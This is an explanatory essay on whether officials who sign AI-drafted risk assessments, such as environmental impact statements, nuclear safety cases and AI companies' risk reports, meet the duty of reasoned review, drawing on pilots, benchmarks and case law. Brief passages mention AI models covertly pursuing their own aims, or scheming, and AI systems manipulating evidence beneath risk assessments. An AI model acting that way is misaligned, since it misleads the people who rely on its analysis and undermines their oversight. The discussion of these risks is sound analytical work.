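# Can risk assessments drafted by AI satisfy the duty of reasoned human review?

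## What does signing a risk assessment promise?

An assessment is a document that states the risks or effects of a project, product or system and supports a decision about it. A transport agency publishes one before it pays for a large new highway, and the operator of a nuclear plant maintains one for as long as the plant runs. A named person or body then signs off on the assessment, which means adopting it and taking responsibility for it. Most people who rely on the assessment don't examine it beyond the signature, which they take as evidence that someone competent weighed the risks.

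AI systems can now draft risk assessments, including the passages that read like deliberation. People learned to trust a signature on these documents when they could hardly produce a long, coherent assessment without spending weeks on its subject. With AI drafting, a long, coherent assessment no longer shows that anyone did that work. The value of a signature on an AI draft therefore depends on what the signer is promising, which varies with the kind of document.

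### Three kinds of assessment

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 requires US federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. It covers more than 100,000 federal actions a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), and the great majority need little paperwork. About 1 percent or fewer need an environmental impact statement, the detailed assessment that the Act requires for actions with significant environmental effects. The statement describes the project's foreseeable effects, its unavoidable harms and a range of alternatives, including doing nothing. It is generally no more than 150 pages long, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex proposal, and the agency generally has two years to finish it.

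The agency in charge may write the statement itself or let the applicant do so. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Agency NEPA Procedures Template*, a non-binding model from the White House's environmental office, allows an applicant or its hired contractor to prepare the statement under the agency's supervision. The agency remains responsible for the content whoever drafts it, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* explains, and it must make an independent evaluation of a document someone else prepared before adopting it.

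For roads, railways and transit, the agency approves a final statement by signing and dating the cover page. Under the federal regulations published in the eCFR, that approval adopts the agency findings in the document but does not commit the agency to fund the project. The agency explains the basis for its choice in a second document, the record of decision, which also summarises the measures that will limit the harm. After that, the applicant must still request any further major approvals or grants. Agencies must combine the two documents where practicable, so a single signature often both adopts the analysis and records the decision. NEPA allows an agency to approve a damaging project as long as it has studied the damage properly.

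Engineers in nuclear power, defence and other hazardous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British military standard, quoted in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A case for flying a helicopter over land by day therefore does not cover flying it over the sea at night.

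In Britain's nuclear industry, the dutyholder, the organisation that must keep the plant safe, writes and owns the safety case. The regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), restated this in June 2026 in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*. Someone inside the company therefore signs off the case, normally a manager with authority over the plant. The company uses the case to decide whether to operate, and ONR uses its inspectors' assessment of the case to help decide whether to allow it. Under ONR's guidance, the company, as licensee, keeps primary responsibility for the installation's safety even when ONR agrees. The June announcement also spoke of returning safety cases to their original purpose as "practical, operational documents", which implies that some had stopped serving that purpose long before AI could lengthen them.

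AI developers have borrowed the form. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), for example, examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. It reports that the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it as exploratory research. If no decision rested on the safety case, nobody had anything to sign off, however good the argument was.

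The newest kind is the risk report, an AI company's published assessment of the catastrophic risks from its own models and safeguards. Anthropic issues one every three to six months under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the version that took effect in July 2026, the company's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then give final approval, deciding whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for developing or deploying models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, learn of the decision afterwards. Both must also approve the report if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks that rival models already pose.

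In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had no plan to release an internal system called "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The same company drafts such a report, signs it and gains from a favourable answer, whereas an impact statement at least passes through a public agency. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing frontier AI risks in 2025, and describe most risk management in the field as still voluntary.

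### Four things a signature can mean

US transport agencies, unlike most signers, spell out what they are vouching for. Under the U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (2026), the signature on a final impact statement certifies that the agency considered the factors the rules mandate, and that the statement reflects the agency's expert judgment and documents the most important considerations. The signature also certifies that the agency judged whatever the statement treats briefly or omits to be "comparatively unimportant".

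Signing a risk assessment is a promise about judgment and does not directly vouch for any particular fact. In general, a signature can mean that the facts are accurate, that the reasoning is sound, that the signer made the judgment personally, or that the signer will answer for the result. When people wrote the whole document, these tended to be true together, so readers had little need to ask which one they were relying on. An AI draft affects each of them differently.

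**Accuracy.** A factual claim is true or false whoever wrote it, and anyone with the source and enough time can check it. But an AI system can produce hundreds of specific, confidently worded claims in an afternoon, while a person still takes about as long as ever to check each one against its source. A human drafter has usually at least opened the survey that the draft cites, but the signer of an AI draft cannot assume that anyone has. Anthropic anticipates a worse case in its policy, where AI systems may come to do much of the research and analysis beneath a risk assessment while also being capable of manipulating evidence. It recommends very high evidentiary standards for that stage, since comparing a claim with its source proves little if the source itself is suspect.

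**Soundness.** An assessment's argument can fail even if every sentence in it is true, for instance because it compares the project only with alternatives that nobody would choose. Here too, it doesn't matter in principle whether a person or a machine wrote the argument, but it matters in practice when the signer has doubts. A human drafter can explain why they argued as they did, and although people misremember and rationalise, the explanation has some connection to the work they did. An AI system will also give an explanation on request, but that explanation is new text and may not match whatever produced the draft. The signer therefore has to test the argument as written. Officials using the Council on Environmental Quality's template would have to do this anyway, because they certify that the analysis is adequate to inform and reasonably explain the agency's final decision.

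**Personal judgment.** AI drafting threatens this promise most directly. A better draft may be more accurate and sound, but it cannot supply personal judgment, which depends on how someone came to adopt the document. Senior officials have long signed statements that their staff wrote, and the transport rule allows for this by having them certify the agency's judgment, without mentioning their own. But staff exercised judgment throughout the drafting, as when a hydrologist decided that the flood data mattered and someone else decided that the noise did not. If an AI system makes those choices, the signing may be the first point at which any person could exercise judgment.

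When an AI drafts the statement, the clause about omissions is the most at risk of being false. It certifies that the agency judged the missing matters comparatively unimportant, which presumably requires someone at the agency to have thought of them. If nobody did, the certificate could be false even though the statement contains no errors and omits only trivial things.

Using AI to draft a risk assessment barely changes the promise to answer for the result. An AI system cannot lose a licence, a job or a lawsuit, so the agency, the licensee or the executives who approved the report remain responsible. A person can make this promise without reading the report. It still has value, because someone who will be held responsible for mistakes has a motive to look for them. But that motive doesn't guarantee careful review, because an organisation might decide to bear the occasional cost of an error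 rather than pay for careful review every time.

### Terms from law and from research on AI

Under US administrative law, an agency that adopts an assessment and acts on it has a duty of reasoned decision-making. It must consider the relevant factors and connect the facts it found to the choice it made. US courts use arbitrary-and-capricious review to decide whether an agency met that duty. The Congressional Research Service describes this review as an inquiry into whether the action was "reasonable and reasonably explained". Judges do not put their own view of the facts in place of the agency's, but they may overturn a decision if, for example, the agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it.

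A court normally judges the decision on the administrative record, the documents that were before the agency when it decided. Of the four promises, the legal duty is therefore closest to soundness. It is harder to say how far the duty also covers what the signing official personally read and thought. Courts also review few of these decisions. Historically, plaintiffs have challenged fewer than 1 percent of the federal actions subject to NEPA, although that figure includes the many small actions that never needed an impact statement. If nobody sues, sign-off may well be the last check on the decision.

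These duties bind federal agencies, but not British plant operators or AI companies that publish risk reports. Readers of a safety case or risk report still want much the same assurance that its signers considered what mattered and can show how the facts led to the choice.

Two more terms come from research on how people work with machines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine left out. A reviewer shows this bias by approving a false figure for groundwater depth because the draft states it confidently, or by never asking about the school next to the site because the draft does not mention one. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable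 judge, who can then concentrate on the disputed points instead of working through everything alone.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company needs a federal permit to build a solvent-recycling plant beside a river. An AI system has drafted a 300-page assessment, the longest NEPA allows even for an extraordinarily complex proposal. The draft contains 400 factual claims that a person could check against a source, such as the distance to the nearest drinking-water well, the river's flow in a dry August, or the result of a cited toxicology paper. It also contains judgments that no source can settle, such as the conclusion that the extra noise would be minor. One official has two days to review the draft before signing.

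Reading 300 pages at two minutes a page, which is brisk for technical prose, takes 600 of the 960 minutes in two eight-hour days. The remaining 360 minutes allow 54 seconds for each of the 400 claims. If a proper check means finding the source and reading the relevant passage, and takes ten minutes, the official can check 36 claims and must take the other 364 on trust. Checking all 400 at that rate would take more than eight working days, in addition to the time needed to read the draft and follow its argument. Experiments would be needed to find out how many errors a reviewer in this position would catch.

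The official could honestly promise within the first minute to answer for the result. The official could vouch for the reasoning within two days if the permit depends on a handful of arguments and the official spends the time on those. The official cannot personally vouch for the accuracy of all 400 claims in that time, and could at most report having checked some. The time needed to form a personal judgment is harder to estimate. An official who knows the river and has permitted similar plants might form a real view of this one in an afternoon, while another might read every page and still have no view beyond the draft's conclusions.

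## Who already drafts assessments with AI, and what do people still do?

Officials like the one in that example, with two days and 300 pages of machine-written text, still seem to be rare in late 2026. The AI tools US agencies use mostly search and summarise old records and sort public comments. When AI has written whole sections of an assessment, it has usually been in a trial, for readers who knew AI had written them and were looking for faults. Officials at the Departments of Energy and Transportation want AI to routinely write first drafts.

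### Environmental review

The Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has been developing a set of tools called PermitAI since 2023, starting with a $300,000 pilot (PNNL, 2024). In *AI in the USA*, Smith, an environmental consultant, puts the funding that followed at $10 million.

PNNL began by collecting old reviews, because each agency kept its own and few had labelled them so that a computer could search them. *NEPATEC v2.0* (Munikoti, Nally and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting corpus of more than 120,000 documents from 60,000 projects, about seven million pages in all. An AI model read the documents and recorded details such as the lead agency and the type of project. The Department of Energy files in this release stop in October 2023, so someone who relied on the corpus alone could miss a newer review of the same site.

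PNNL then built tools on top of the corpus. SearchNEPA finds past reviews, and a chatbot called ChatNEPA answers questions about them. CommentNEPA splits letters from the public into separate comments, summarises them and files each under a heading. Agency experts then work out the responses. WriteNEPA produces an outline of a new assessment, fills it in with information from defined sources and checks the text against authorised sources. According to PNNL's *PermitAI* page, the tools "support, not replace" expert review, and drafts cite their sources so that experts can verify them. PNNL does not specify there how many citations an expert should check.

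About 750 people have tested PermitAI, according to slides from PNNL's *PermitAI* team. Agencies that have joined the testing or are now joining include the Environmental Protection Agency, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The team is still looking for a commercial partner or more money to finish the technology, so PermitAI is a large pilot and not yet a standard part of federal permitting.

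PermitAI also helps agencies prepare categorical exclusions, short documents recording that a routine project needs no detailed study. Most NEPA reviews take this form. The Department of Energy's exclusion files in the corpus average about two pages, so a signer could check every line, whether a person or an AI drafted it. Final impact statements are much longer, averaging 661 pages in a federal sample from 2013 to 2018, before Congress set the current page limits.

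PNNL and OpenAI tested AI on impact statements, the longer kind of document, in *DraftNEPABench* (Acharya, Lakha and colleagues). AI agents wrote new drafts of 102 sections or parts of sections from published statements, using reference documents. For each task, one of 19 experts with drafting experience described the project, listed the references and specified what the section should contain. The agent then made a plan, converted the references to text, searched them, wrote a draft and checked it for completeness. This took 8 to 14 minutes on average, depending on the agent.

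Three AI models then compared each draft with the published section and scored it from 1 to 5. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged 4.54 for clarity and 3.47 for accuracy, where both missing and wrong facts lowered the accuracy score. The gap was wider for a simpler set-up, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote from passages found by a search. Those drafts scored 4.11 for clarity and 1.90 for accuracy, so a reviewer who judged them by how well they read would have greatly overestimated their accuracy.

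Human experts gave higher scores, including 4.12 for Claude Code's accuracy. But they graded only 25 tasks, and for each one AI judges had already used the published text to pick the best of five drafts. An official assessing a new project has no published text to compare drafts with. The experts also found that revising some drafts from OpenAI's Codex would take more effort than writing the section unaided. All these agents ran on 2025 models, and current models would probably score higher.

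Even better models would not replace the work experts did beforehand. In one task, on land use and scenery at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the instructions told the agent to describe what the public could see of the site, including its lights at night, so an expert had already decided that the lights mattered. Only one of the 102 tasks asked for a section on alternatives, and three asked for mitigation measures, because those sections rely heavily on the agency and the applicant. The benchmark therefore measures how well AI writes a section after a person has decided what belongs in it.

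PNNL now plans search tools that would help companies prepare their own permit documents, according to its *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026). If an applicant and the agency both rely on the same collection of documents, they may miss the same things.

### Federal rules

A proposed regulation on aircraft or gas pipelines contains a risk assessment. In the preamble, the agency explains what danger the rule addresses and why it chose this remedy. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to use Google's Gemini to write such rules. The report was based on internal records and interviews with six staff members.

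At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter typed in topic keywords, and Gemini returned something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document that opens a new rule to public comment. One person who watched recalled that the regulatory text seemed to be missing. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work and staff could do the rest, which one employee took to mean that their job would be to "proofread this machine product". By the staff's account, the presenter gave Gemini no accident data or engineering studies, so anyone checking the draft's reasons would have had to find the evidence themselves.

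The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. A staff member recalled the presenter describing most of the content of preambles as "word salad". An agency shows its reasoned decision-making in the preamble, so staff who treated it as filler would only be proofreading the part that most needs their judgment.

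ProPublica found one rule that the department had drafted with AI, a Federal Aviation Administration rule that had not yet been published. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" for a wider federal effort, but two administration technology officials doubted this description, and one attributed it to marketing.

Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought the tools were worth trying, but with a lot of scepticism. The department also had fewer people left to check the drafts, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in about a year, including more than 100 lawyers.

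### Reactor licensing

The most detailed account of AI drafting comes from Idaho National Laboratory. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a Microsoft tool to write the first chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in the laboratory's test building. They gave the tool design descriptions, engineering calculations, a hazard evaluation and an outline from an industry template, and wrote a prompt for each section. The tool split the source documents into chunks, retrieved the ones that seemed relevant and passed them to AI agents that wrote and reviewed the text. Nuclear safety analysts then read the chapter and commented on it.

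The analysts found emergency cooling systems and boric acid controls that belong to other kinds of reactor. They also found a power of 600 megawatts in a chapter about a building meant for reactors of up to 20 megawatts, and remarks that the AI agents had made to one another. In a section that the team examined separately, the tool gave the containment building's maximum leak rate as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the design document gave 5,500. A specialist in gas-cooled reactors would probably notice the boric acid at once, but the wrong leak rate looks plausible, and a reviewer would have to open the design document to find the error.

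The tool ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, because the government's secure cloud offered no newer generation. The team later gave the same prompt to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both got the leak rate right, but GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong.

The tool's settings also affected the content. When the team let it draw on loosely related passages, it added features, such as a secondary control centre, that are plausible at a nuclear site but had no clear basis in the source documents. When the team restricted it to the closest matches, it left out the figures for wind and snow loads. A reviewer who sees only the finished chapter cannot tell which setting produced it.

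A larger test followed in March 2026, when Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, turned the safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of a licence application, according to DOE's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026). Specialists had written the input documents and the instructions for each step, including a rule that the tool must cite its sources, as Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reported.

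An expert then reviewed the output for accuracy, missing information, consistency and grammar, and judged it about what one would expect of a "Revision 0", or first version. The department gave no error rate, but its spokesperson said the tool had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. A reactor may normally run at one temperature and remain safe up to a higher one, so confusing the two in an application misstates the margin between them.

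Commercial applicants may soon have a reason to copy the method. In October 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finalised a rule that lets them reuse analyses and test data from government demonstration projects, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026). Among existing plants, Diablo Canyon in California was already deploying an AI platform from the startup Atomic Canyon in mid-2025, according to Axios' *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script* (2025). Atomic Canyon launched an assistant for the wider US fleet a year later, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026).

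The NRC also uses AI. Its January 2026 inventory, *How We Are Using AI*, lists as deployed a tool called SimplifAI, which retrieves and generates text for licensing and other work. ChatGPT Enterprise and a government version of Gemini were still in pre-deployment. The NRC states that AI does not substitute for professional judgment. Its chief data officer said in June that AI was shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

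The Department of Energy also plans a "reviewing agent" to check AI-written applications against NRC guidance before submission. If AI writes and checks an application and then helps the regulator read it, the people at each stage could easily assume that someone else had read it closely.

### Do readers know that AI wrote it?

The public knows about SimplifAI because the NRC, following White House guidance, publishes an inventory of its AI uses. The inventory lists the tools the agency uses, so it doesn't show whether AI wrote any part of a particular safety review.

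Applicants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may not have to disclose AI drafting. In 2024 the NRC finished reviewing its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and concluded that they were generally sufficient for AI, though some areas needed clarification. An NRC staff overview updated in November 2026 mentions no duty to disclose that AI drafted a submission. ProPublica's report on the Transportation Department mentions no plan to label rules that Gemini drafts.

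PermitAI's corpus has a field for the agency or contractor that prepared each document, but none for whether AI helped. As agencies add new statements, later users may be unable to tell which ones were written with AI, and drafting tools will draw on those as well as the rest.

Knowing that AI wrote a draft helps a reviewer decide where to look. For example, an analyst may check whether the draft includes features of other reactors, a mistake that a colleague who had worked on the design would be unlikely to make. A general notice that AI assisted would help less, because it wouldn't show which passages a person had already checked.

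### The case for speed and the cost of checking

Supporters of AI drafting can point to delays in nuclear licensing. ANS's *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025) reported that the United States now allows at most 18 months to license a commercial reactor design. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, contrasts that limit with the roughly seven years and $500 million the process took for NuScale, a developer of small reactors.

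AI can also do work that people rarely have time for, such as searching seven million pages of old reviews for the few that concern a similar project. Smith adds that language models can flag inconsistencies across permit applications. In the Everstar test, Gordian listed information missing from its source documents, and the Energy Department's spokesperson argued that such gaps might otherwise survive several rounds of human review. These uses help a reviewer form a judgment, whereas drafting takes over work that used to help staff form one.

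The claims about speed rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Tool or test | Claimed speed or saving | Basis of the claim | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchNEPA | About 50% more efficient research | Feedback from testers, according to PNNL | None given |
| CommentNEPA | 94% less time on average | More than ten trials with agencies' comments, according to PNNL | Sorting "generally" similar to experts', with no figure |
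| AI agents on DraftNEPABench | 1 to 5 hours per subsection, or up to about 15% | Judgment of 19 experts, according to PNNL | Scores on 102 tasks |
| Microsoft tool at Idaho | About 50% less drafting time | Reviewers' estimate, according to Sinha Roy and colleagues | Reviewers' comments, and scores for one section |
| Everstar's Gordian | One day instead of four to six weeks | Energy Department's comparison with a typical team, according to DOE | An expert's review, with no figures |
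| Gemini at the Transportation Department | A draft rule in 20 minutes | General counsel's remark, according to ProPublica | None given |

The smallest saving comes from the only project that scored accuracy across many drafting tasks. Everstar's one day is the time to generate the document, whereas the four to six weeks is the time a team takes to complete it. None of these sources describes measuring how long people took to turn a drafting tool's output into something they would sign. An agency would need that figure, because an hour saved in writing doesn't help much if someone then spends an hour finding the wrong leak rate.

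Practitioners in both fields also complained that the drafts were too general. PNNL's experts found that Google's agent used generic NEPA language and was weak on geographic detail. The Idaho analysts found that one chapter seemed to describe gas-cooled reactors in general. An official may learn nothing about a particular project from text that is true of most projects. Such text may also take up time later. Dave found that requests for more information, audits and similar exchanges dominate the dealings between the NRC and applicants, and a vague application leads to more of them.

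AI did better on simpler descriptive sections, such as existing air quality, than on sections that required integrating data or analytical judgment. Microsoft's nuclear tool assembles licensing documents from existing engineering and safety material for people to verify afterwards, NEI Magazine reported. It does not attempt the analysis. If nobody has surveyed the wetland beside a proposed plant, such a tool has no survey to draw on, but it may still produce a convincing paragraph about wetlands.

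## When may an official adopt a draft written by an interested party?

For decades before AI could draft an assessment, US officials signed assessments written by power authorities, state highway departments and consultants, many of whom wanted the project to go ahead. A federal court objected in 1972, and Congress later allowed the practice in stages. But Congress has never specified how much checking an agency's independent evaluation of such a draft requires.

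### The Greene County power line

In 1968 the Power Authority of the State of New York applied to build a pumped-storage power plant. One of its transmission lines would cut a strip 35 miles long and 150 feet wide across two counties and through the Durham Valley. A county planning board, a town and a residents' association opposed the line.

NEPA took effect in January 1970. The Federal Power Commission, which licensed such projects, responded by making each applicant for a major project write its own environmental statement. The Power Authority filed one in March 1971. The Commission checked that the statement's form was sufficient, sent it to other agencies for comment and ordered a hearing. It planned to issue its own statement only with the final decision.

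In *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission* (1972), the Second Circuit ruled that the Commission had "abdicated a significant part of its responsibility" by substituting the applicant's statement for its own. The court's most obvious worry was that an applicant would base its statement on self-serving assumptions. The applicant in this case, the Power Authority, began its statement by declaring that neither building nor running the power line would have any significant adverse impact.

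The court also had objections that did not depend on bias. Opponents usually lacked the money and technical expertise to produce their own proper analysis, so the Commission could not act as an umpire between them and the applicant. The Commission answered that its staff had researched alternative routes in the field and given written testimony. The court replied that testimony could not replace "a single coherent and comprehensive environmental analysis" that others could scrutinise during the review. It feared that without one, the applicant's statement would produce a "status quo syndrome" and alternatives might be lost.

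The court ordered the Commission's staff to write a statement before the hearing examiner's initial decision, so that opponents could comment on it and use it to cross-examine witnesses for both the Power Authority and the Commission. But the court saw nothing wrong with using the applicant's statement to get other agencies' advice. It also declined to halt two other lines that the Commission had approved without any environmental statement, because construction was far advanced and nobody had objected in time. It also gave the Commission credit for investigating alternative routes itself.

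In 1976 the same court ruled that the Commission had met its NEPA duties when it authorised a line through the Durham Valley, according to ELR's *Greene County Planning Bd. v. Federal Power Comm'n* (1976). The opponents had won the right to an analysis by the Commission, which still approved the line.

### How applicants came to write the statements

The Second Circuit applied the same reasoning to state governments in 1974, when it held that Vermont's highway department could not write the environmental statement for a federally funded road. State departments wrote many such statements, and in 1975 Congress amended NEPA to let them continue.

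The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Redline of the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025) reproduces that provision, which covers projects funded by federal grants to states if the state agency has statewide jurisdiction and is responsible for the project. The federal official must provide guidance, help prepare the statement and independently evaluate it before adopting it. The official also remains responsible for the "scope, objectivity, and content of the entire statement".

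Private applicants had to wait longer to write their own impact statements. The "Agency responsibility" section of the Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 government-wide regulations required the agency or a contractor it chose to write the statement, and the contractor had to declare that it had no financial or other interest in the outcome. An applicant could supply information and write an environmental assessment, the shorter document an agency uses to decide whether a project needs a full impact statement. The agency had to evaluate whatever the applicant supplied, but it was supposed to verify acceptable work without redoing it. The impact statement had to name the people responsible for the evaluation.

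A 2020 revision let applicants write impact statements too, under agency supervision (Martin and Perls, 2025, *Decoding Agencies' New NEPA Procedures*). In 2023, Congress wrote this into the statute, requiring each lead agency to have procedures that let a project sponsor prepare the document under the agency's supervision (U.S. Code, *Title 42*). The agency "shall independently evaluate the environmental document and shall take responsibility for the contents".

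The 2023 wording requires less of officials than the 1975 wording. Under the 1975 wording, a federal official must guide a state agency and take part in its drafting. Under the 2023 wording, an agency supervising a private sponsor "may" offer guidance and help. Congress also left out the word "objectivity" in 2023. A private company usually has at least as much to gain from approval as a state highway department, so one might have expected Congress to apply the stricter conditions to the company.

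In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order behind the government-wide regulations. The Council removed the regulations that April after concluding that it might lack authority to bind other agencies. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* made the removal final in January 2026. For documents that sponsors write, officials now have one sentence of statute on independent evaluation and any requirements in their own agency's procedures.

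Martin and Perls found that the Council's 2025 template for those procedures dropped a 2024 requirement for agencies to ensure that sponsors' documents have professional and scientific integrity and use reliable data. Agencies still have a general duty under NEPA to ensure the integrity of every environmental document.

### What one department asks of the signer

The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) require more than the template. The responsible official decides whether an applicant may write the document, and may demand more information, change the methods or abandon the draft at any time. The applicant must submit all its relevant studies, surveys and technical reports and disclose any interest in the outcome. It must also certify that the package is complete and that it prepared the analysis with professional and scientific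 integrity.

The official must then verify that the analysis, including the applicant's methods, meets the law and the department's standards, and record that review in the approved document. If the office lacks the expertise, it may rely on another part of the department or a cooperating agency to check the technical work. Applicants may not write the record of decision.

A contractor that the department hires to write the document must declare that it has no interest in the outcome, whereas an applicant that writes it must only disclose its interest. Some commenters objected that this invited bias. The department answered that applicants have an interest by definition, so Congress had settled the matter by allowing them to write the documents. That is a fair reading of the statute, but it doesn't make an applicant's draft any less self-serving, so the official who evaluates the draft has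 to catch the bias that the ban on interested drafters used to prevent.

The rule barely specifies how thorough the evaluation must be. Bureaus "may" issue guidance on how to document it, and when a contractor wrote the draft, the official need only document the evaluation "briefly". Under these provisions, a conscientious official could review the draft closely, but a hurried one could just write a paragraph stating that the analysis meets the standards, and a reader of the finished document might not be able to tell the difference.

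Congress has been much more precise about speed. Since 2025, the U.S. Code's *Project sponsor opt-in fees for environmental reviews* (2025) has let a sponsor pay for a faster review. The agency must then finish an impact statement within one year of announcing it, instead of the usual two, and an environmental assessment within 180 days of payment. If the sponsor writes the document, it pays 125 percent of what the agency expects to spend on supervising the work and on any drafting of its own. Interior's handbook now includes procedures for these reviews, according to WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026). The extra money might pay for closer supervision, but the agency has half the usual time to supervise.

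A sponsor can also go to court if an agency misses an ordinary deadline. Agencies must report missed deadlines to Congress every year, but they do not have to report how thoroughly they evaluated sponsors' drafts. Officials therefore face more pressure to meet a deadline than to take another month to check a draft.

### How much checking has been enough

The Vermont road case returned to the Second Circuit after Congress changed the law, and in 1976 the court accepted the state's statement. According to the opinion, available on Justia, federal officials kept in frequent contact with the state during the drafting and spoke two or three times a week with the state official mainly responsible for the statement. A federal engineer also travelled to the proposed route, where the visiting group noted and discussed environmental considerations.

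Almost all of that work happened before the statement was finished. An engineer who has walked a route knows whether it crosses a marsh and can notice if the draft leaves the marsh out. But the official in the solvent-recycling plant example first sees the assessment as a finished 300-page document. That official might read more closely than the federal engineer did and still know less about the site.

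AI drafting could remove much of this earlier work. An agent that writes a section in minutes leaves no time for two or three conversations a week. Officials could still take part by choosing the sources, deciding which effects matter and visiting the site before anyone runs the model. That involvement might resemble what the court accepted in Vermont. Merely requesting a draft and then reading every page would not.

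Courts have also excused a drafter's conflict of interest when the agency supervised the work well. In *Associations Working for Aurora's Residential Environment v. Colorado Department of Transportation* (1998), a contractor had prepared the environmental study for a highway project while allegedly expecting later work on the same project. The Tenth Circuit asked whether any breach of the conflict rules had compromised the objectivity and integrity of the process, and found that the government's oversight was enough to cure any defect.

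A biased drafter therefore doesn't automatically spoil a document, and the same should be true of an error-prone machine. But oversight can cure either problem only if officials actually carry it out. Neither case sets a minimum number of hours, pages or facts that an official must check. A fixed minimum would make little sense, since a two-page record for a replacement culvert needs less checking than a statement for a mine.

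### Handing over the decision

An agency can take responsibility for a document and still let someone else make the choice. The D.C. Circuit dealt with this problem in *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004). Under a 1996 law, established phone companies had to lease parts of their networks to competitors that would be impaired without them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was supposed to decide which parts, but for some, including the switches that served homes and small businesses, it left the decision to state utility commissions.

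The court ruled that it could not. An agency can generally let its own subordinates decide, because it clearly remains responsible for what they do. It cannot hand a decision to an outside body, public or private, unless Congress has authorised it. When an outsider decides, the public may not know whom to hold accountable, and the outsider may not share the agency's goals. Outsiders can still gather facts and give advice, as long as the agency makes the final decision. But an agency that rubber-stamps an outsider's decision cannot defend itself by calling that decision "advice".

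An AI model does not clearly belong to either group. An agency that runs the model itself plainly remains responsible, much as it does for its staff. But a private company usually trained the model, and the agency may not know why it rates the loss of one wetland as minor and another as serious. An agency would be safest treating the model's output as outside facts and advice, which it may use freely so long as an official makes the decision.

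Under that approach, the official must be able to reject the draft's conclusion and must consider doing so. An official who has no time to write anything different, or who needs a supervisor's permission to depart from the model's recommendation, has formal authority but little choice. *U.S. Telecom* concerned a federal agency that had openly assigned decisions to others, so it would not directly settle the case of an official who approves every AI draft without thinking. But the court's warning about rubber-stamping fits that official well.

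Interior's ban on applicants writing decision documents helps keep the decision inside the department, but it covers only applicants and the contractors they direct. The provisions on outside drafting do not prevent an official from using the department's own AI system to write the record of decision.

### Judges who borrow a party's words

Trial judges sometimes ask the winning side's lawyers to draft the court's findings of fact. The Supreme Court considered the practice in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), in which a woman said a North Carolina city had rejected her for a job as recreation director because of her sex. The trial judge decided in her favour, explained why in a short memorandum and asked her lawyers to propose fuller findings. The city responded at length to their draft, and the judge then issued findings that differed considerably from it.

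An appeals court examined those findings with special suspicion because of how the judge had prepared them, and ruled for the city. The Supreme Court reversed. It criticised judges who copy a party's findings word for word, particularly when the findings are bare conclusions with no citations to the record. But it said that copied findings are still the trial court's own, and that an appeals court may overturn them only if they are clearly erroneous.

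An official who copied an AI draft could find some support in this ruling, because the Supreme Court cared more about whether the findings were right than about who first wrote them. But the judge in this case had not simply copied, so the Court did not have to decide whether to excuse pure copying.

Two facts limit how far *Anderson* extends. The judge had heard the evidence and reached a decision before asking for a draft, so the draft put into words a decision already made. Officials who use AI to write first drafts see a conclusion before they have formed their own. The judge also had the losing side's objections. The city had a strong incentive to find mistakes in the draft, and its lawyers knew the case as well as the lawyers who wrote it.

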